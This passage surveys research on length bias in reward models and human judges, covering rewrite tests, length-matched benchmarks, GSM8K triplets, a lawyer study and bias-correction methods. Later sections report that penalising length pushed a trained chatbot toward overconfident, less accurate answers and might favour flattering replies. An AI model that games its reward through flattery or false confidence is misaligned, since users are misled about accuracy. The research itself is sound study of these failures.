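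In tests of several leading reward models, length effects were much smaller with this method than in a plain comparison of long and short responses. The paper concludes that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of plain comparisons. The later result from Bharadwaj and colleagues doesn't contradict this. They also rewrote every response twice, but they tested different reward models, and a preference in 60% of pairs is compatible with a small average effect on the scores.

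*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea to edit reward models. It trains a small network to find the internal patterns that correspond to features such as length and confidence. It uses rewrites that lengthen and shorten responses to identify which direction corresponds to "longer". A separate part of the training captures changes that all the rewrites have in common, to keep traces of the rewriter separate from length.

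The method assumes that side effects are the same in both directions, which is doubtful for length because lengthening tends to add facts and examples and shortening tends to remove them. The two final texts may be equally polished but differ in content, so the method can't separate extra words from extra content unless someone also checks the content.

### Different content at one length

An evaluator can instead keep the length fixed and change the content. Kim and colleagues sort responses into five bins by length and treat responses in the same bin as equally long. They then write worse versions of a response that stay in its bin, for example by removing details or substituting other information. A reward model that reliably prefers the original must be responding to something other than length.

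Comparing responses matched by length shows whether a model can judge content when length gives no help, but not how much its score would change with length. The match is approximate, since two responses in the "very long" bin could differ by hundreds of words. Replacing a useful detail with filler makes a response vaguer, less dense and less informative, so the result can't show which of these changes affected the model's score.

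Hu and colleagues applied length matching to a whole benchmark. The original AlpacaEval compares each chatbot's answer with a fixed reference answer, regardless of length. Their version, AdapAlpaca, chooses a reference answer in the same length range as the chatbot's. They tested chatbots on both versions before and after direct preference optimisation, a method of training a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The training raised win rates on both, but more on the original benchmark. Part of the apparent improvement was therefore associated with longer answers, but some remained when lengths were matched.

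### Short correct, long correct and incorrect answers

Mathematics problems make content easier to control because both short and long solutions can reach the right answer. Fein and colleagues built triplets from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two or three times as long, averaging 477 words.

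Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with both the short and the long correct one. If length doesn't matter, the model should pick the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

| Reward model | Accuracy with short correct solution | Accuracy with long correct solution | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
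| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa, a model from 2023, couldn't tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. Its 83.7% accuracy when the correct solution was long probably reflects a preference for long text rather than skill in mathematics. The four newer models instead chose an incorrect solution more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to avoid rewarding verbosity, and Fein and colleagues suggest that they overcorrected.

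A test of length dependence therefore has to be two-sided. All four newer models, including the one that lost 25 points, would have passed a one-sided test for a preference for long responses. Averaging over models also hides the effect, because the five changes average only −4.8 points.

The triplets don't fully isolate length. Only the long solution was rewritten, and the rewriting model added explanations and context and may have introduced mistakes, which a good reward model should penalise. A rewritten solution of the original length would show how much of the drop comes from rewriting. Adding a long incorrect solution would cover all four combinations of length and correctness, so an evaluator could measure the effect of length separately for right and wrong answers and see whether a long wrong answer beats a short right one.

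Whether scores rise or fall with length also depends on the test's design. On RewardBench 2, the scores of the same four newer models correlated positively with length, at 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. These correlations pool different prompts, and longer responses in the benchmark may be better. A model can therefore give longer responses higher scores overall and still give a correct solution a lower score when it is padded.

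### Reversing which answer is longer

The same kind of test works on human annotators. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to evaluate answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, following instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The better answer was longer in 99.3% of comparisons, and the lawyers preferred the better answer in 66.9%.

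The original data gave little sign that length influenced the lawyers. They chose the better answer 64% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 66% when it was largest, and a regression on the size of the difference showed no significant effect (p = 0.21). But the better answer was shorter in too few pairs for the data to show what would happen in that case.

Yang and colleagues therefore reversed it. They kept the excellent answer and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one with the same quality instruction and a target length of

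T = 2 × (length of excellent answer) − (length of weaker answer).

If the excellent answer had 1,200 words and the weaker one 800, the weaker one's replacement would have about 1,600, making it about 400 words longer than the excellent answer instead of 400 words shorter. Twelve of the original lawyers then rejudged 300 of their earlier pairs with the new answers.

| Comparison | Judgements | Excellent answer preferred before | After | Drop in points (95% interval) |
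|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers assume that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the contribution of length and Q the contribution of everything else, then

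50% + Q + L = 70.3% and 50% + Q − L = 43.7%.

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so about 66% of the excellent answer's original 20.3-point advantage was associated with length. The estimate is imprecise. The interval for the remaining share is 6% to 57%, and it accounts for repeated annotators but not for repeated tasks.

Yang and colleagues don't call the 66% a length bias. Claude wrote new answers rather than padding the old ones, and a 1,600-word legal analysis may cover issues that an 800-word one leaves out. The excellent answer stayed the same, but its competitor may have become better as well as longer. The experiment shows that lawyers' preferences can reverse when the weaker instruction produces the longer answer, but it can't show whether the lawyers favored length itself or more thorough work.

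### Is a preference for longer answers a bias?

Hu and colleagues argue that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. They divide the quality of a response into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of offensive language. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured by its conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. Information mass tends to grow with length.

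GPT-4 was both the writer and the judge in tests of this idea. Answers repeated three times, which made them three times as long without adding information, won less than half of their comparisons with the originals. Answers that GPT-4 wrote when told to be biased, illogical or offensive also lost most of the time, even when their information mass was about the same as the originals'. When GPT-4 was told only to give more or less detail, the detailed answers did best and the concise ones worst.

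The repetition test rules out the simplest kind of length bias, in which the longer answer always wins. It doesn't show that length has no effect of its own, because a penalty for saying everything three times could outweigh a modest bonus for length. The division into desirability and information mass is also hard to refute. GPT-4 rated answers full of broad, unrelated details poorly, although their measured information was similar. Hu and colleagues attribute this to low desirability, but low desirability could explain almost any result that information mass fails to predict.

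Even if the explanation is right, the question of whether the preference is a fault remains open. Hu and colleagues propose comparing answers of equal length, which removes some of the credit for giving more information. That makes sense for comparing chatbots that could all write more if asked, but it would be a mistake when one legal memo is longer than another because it deals with an exception the other missed.

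The other studies avoid the problem by choosing a different standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues use people's choices, so a model's preference for length is a fault only when it is stronger or weaker than people's. Fein and colleagues use correctness and accept that scores may vary with length, as long as verbosity alone doesn't make a model choose a wrong answer. These standards can conflict. The lawyers in JudgmentBench often preferred the longer answer. A reward model that matched them would meet the first standard, but the same preference could lead it to choose a long wrong answer over a short right one in mathematics.

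### What can happen when developers remove length dependence

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by training them on extra pairs in which the chosen response is preferred to an exaggerated version of the rejected one. The models' preference for the longer version fell by 15.2 points (95% interval 0.7 to 29.7), which brought it much closer to people's. But a model can match people's overall rate without matching their individual choices, and disagreement with people on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points (interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0). For list formatting and agreement with the user, disagreement rose by about 4 to 5 points. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, though neither rise is statistically significant.

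Fein and colleagues instead edited the models' internal representations. They averaged the representations of long correct solutions, subtracted the average for short correct ones, and treated the result as the direction for length. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the representation of a response, the edit replaces h with

h − (p · h) p,

which removes the part of h that points along p. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on long correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and its accuracy on short ones stayed at about 81%. On RewardBench 2, however, its accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.9% and the correlation between its scores and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44. The same edit therefore reduced length dependence in one test and increased it in another.

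Lamparth and colleagues retested a correction published by Huang and colleagues in 2025, which estimates how the average score changes with length and subtracts that trend. The average pooled correlation with length on AlpacaEval prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But the correlation within prompts was negative after the correction for the four most recent reward models, and for three of them it was larger in magnitude than before. When each of the five corrected models was used to pick the best of several responses, the length-controlled win rate fell for two and rose for two. In mathematics, one model's picks became 3.6 points less accurate.

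Removing a bias can also expose another that it had been offsetting. In an invented example, a reward model adds 1 point for length and 1.5 points for a confident tone to the true quality of each response:

| Response | True quality | Length bonus | Confidence bonus | Original score | Score without length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and careful | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Short and overconfident | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

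The original model picks the better response, but it picks the worse one when the length bonus is removed. Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of shift reward bias substitution and distinguish it from overcorrection, in which quality falls but no other unwanted feature replaces length.

They observed such a shift when training a chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a reward model whose score they lowered by 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens of response. They trained the chatbot four times at each penalty.

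| Measure | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so testing only on benchmarks of that kind would have missed the drawbacks of the shorter answers.

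The likely reason is that expressions of doubt add words, and reward models already tend to score them lower. In tests by Fein and colleagues, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. A length penalty lowers the reward for such phrases further, which encourages the chatbot to leave them out. This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen partly because shorter responses left the chatbot less room to work out an answer.

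Other features may also vary with length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict and been judged at fault by other readers. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore also favour flattery, although the training experiment found no significant change in how often the chatbot gave in to users.

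Repeating the original length test can't detect these problems. If a developer estimates the length coefficient on a dataset and subtracts the estimated effect of length from the scores, the new coefficient on that dataset will be zero by construction. Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general result by constructing four cases that differ only in the starting chatbot, with the same reward model, correction, test data and true quality scores. Every score computed on the test data is the same in all four cases. Yet after training, one chatbot improves cleanly, one improves but picks up another unwanted feature, one shifts to another feature without improving, and one gets worse through overcorrection.

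They recommend using the corrected reward model to select responses from, or to train, at least two different chatbots, then measuring the length, confidence, flattery and correctness of the resulting responses. None of the 30 published correction studies they reviewed reported enough to show that the correction had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere.

Some corrections look better on this kind of test. Liu and colleagues edited five reward models to reduce their dependence on several features at once. On Arena-StyleConflict, a set of human votes in which style and preference conflict, accuracy rose by 18.0 points on average. Part of that gain is expected, because weakening a model's preference for style must help when the response people rejected has the preferred style. Stronger evidence comes from using one edited model to select responses and to train two chatbots. Unnecessary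 verbosity and flattery fell, while quality stayed about the same according to Claude Sonnet 5, which rated the responses. It did not rate their confidence, which rose when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.
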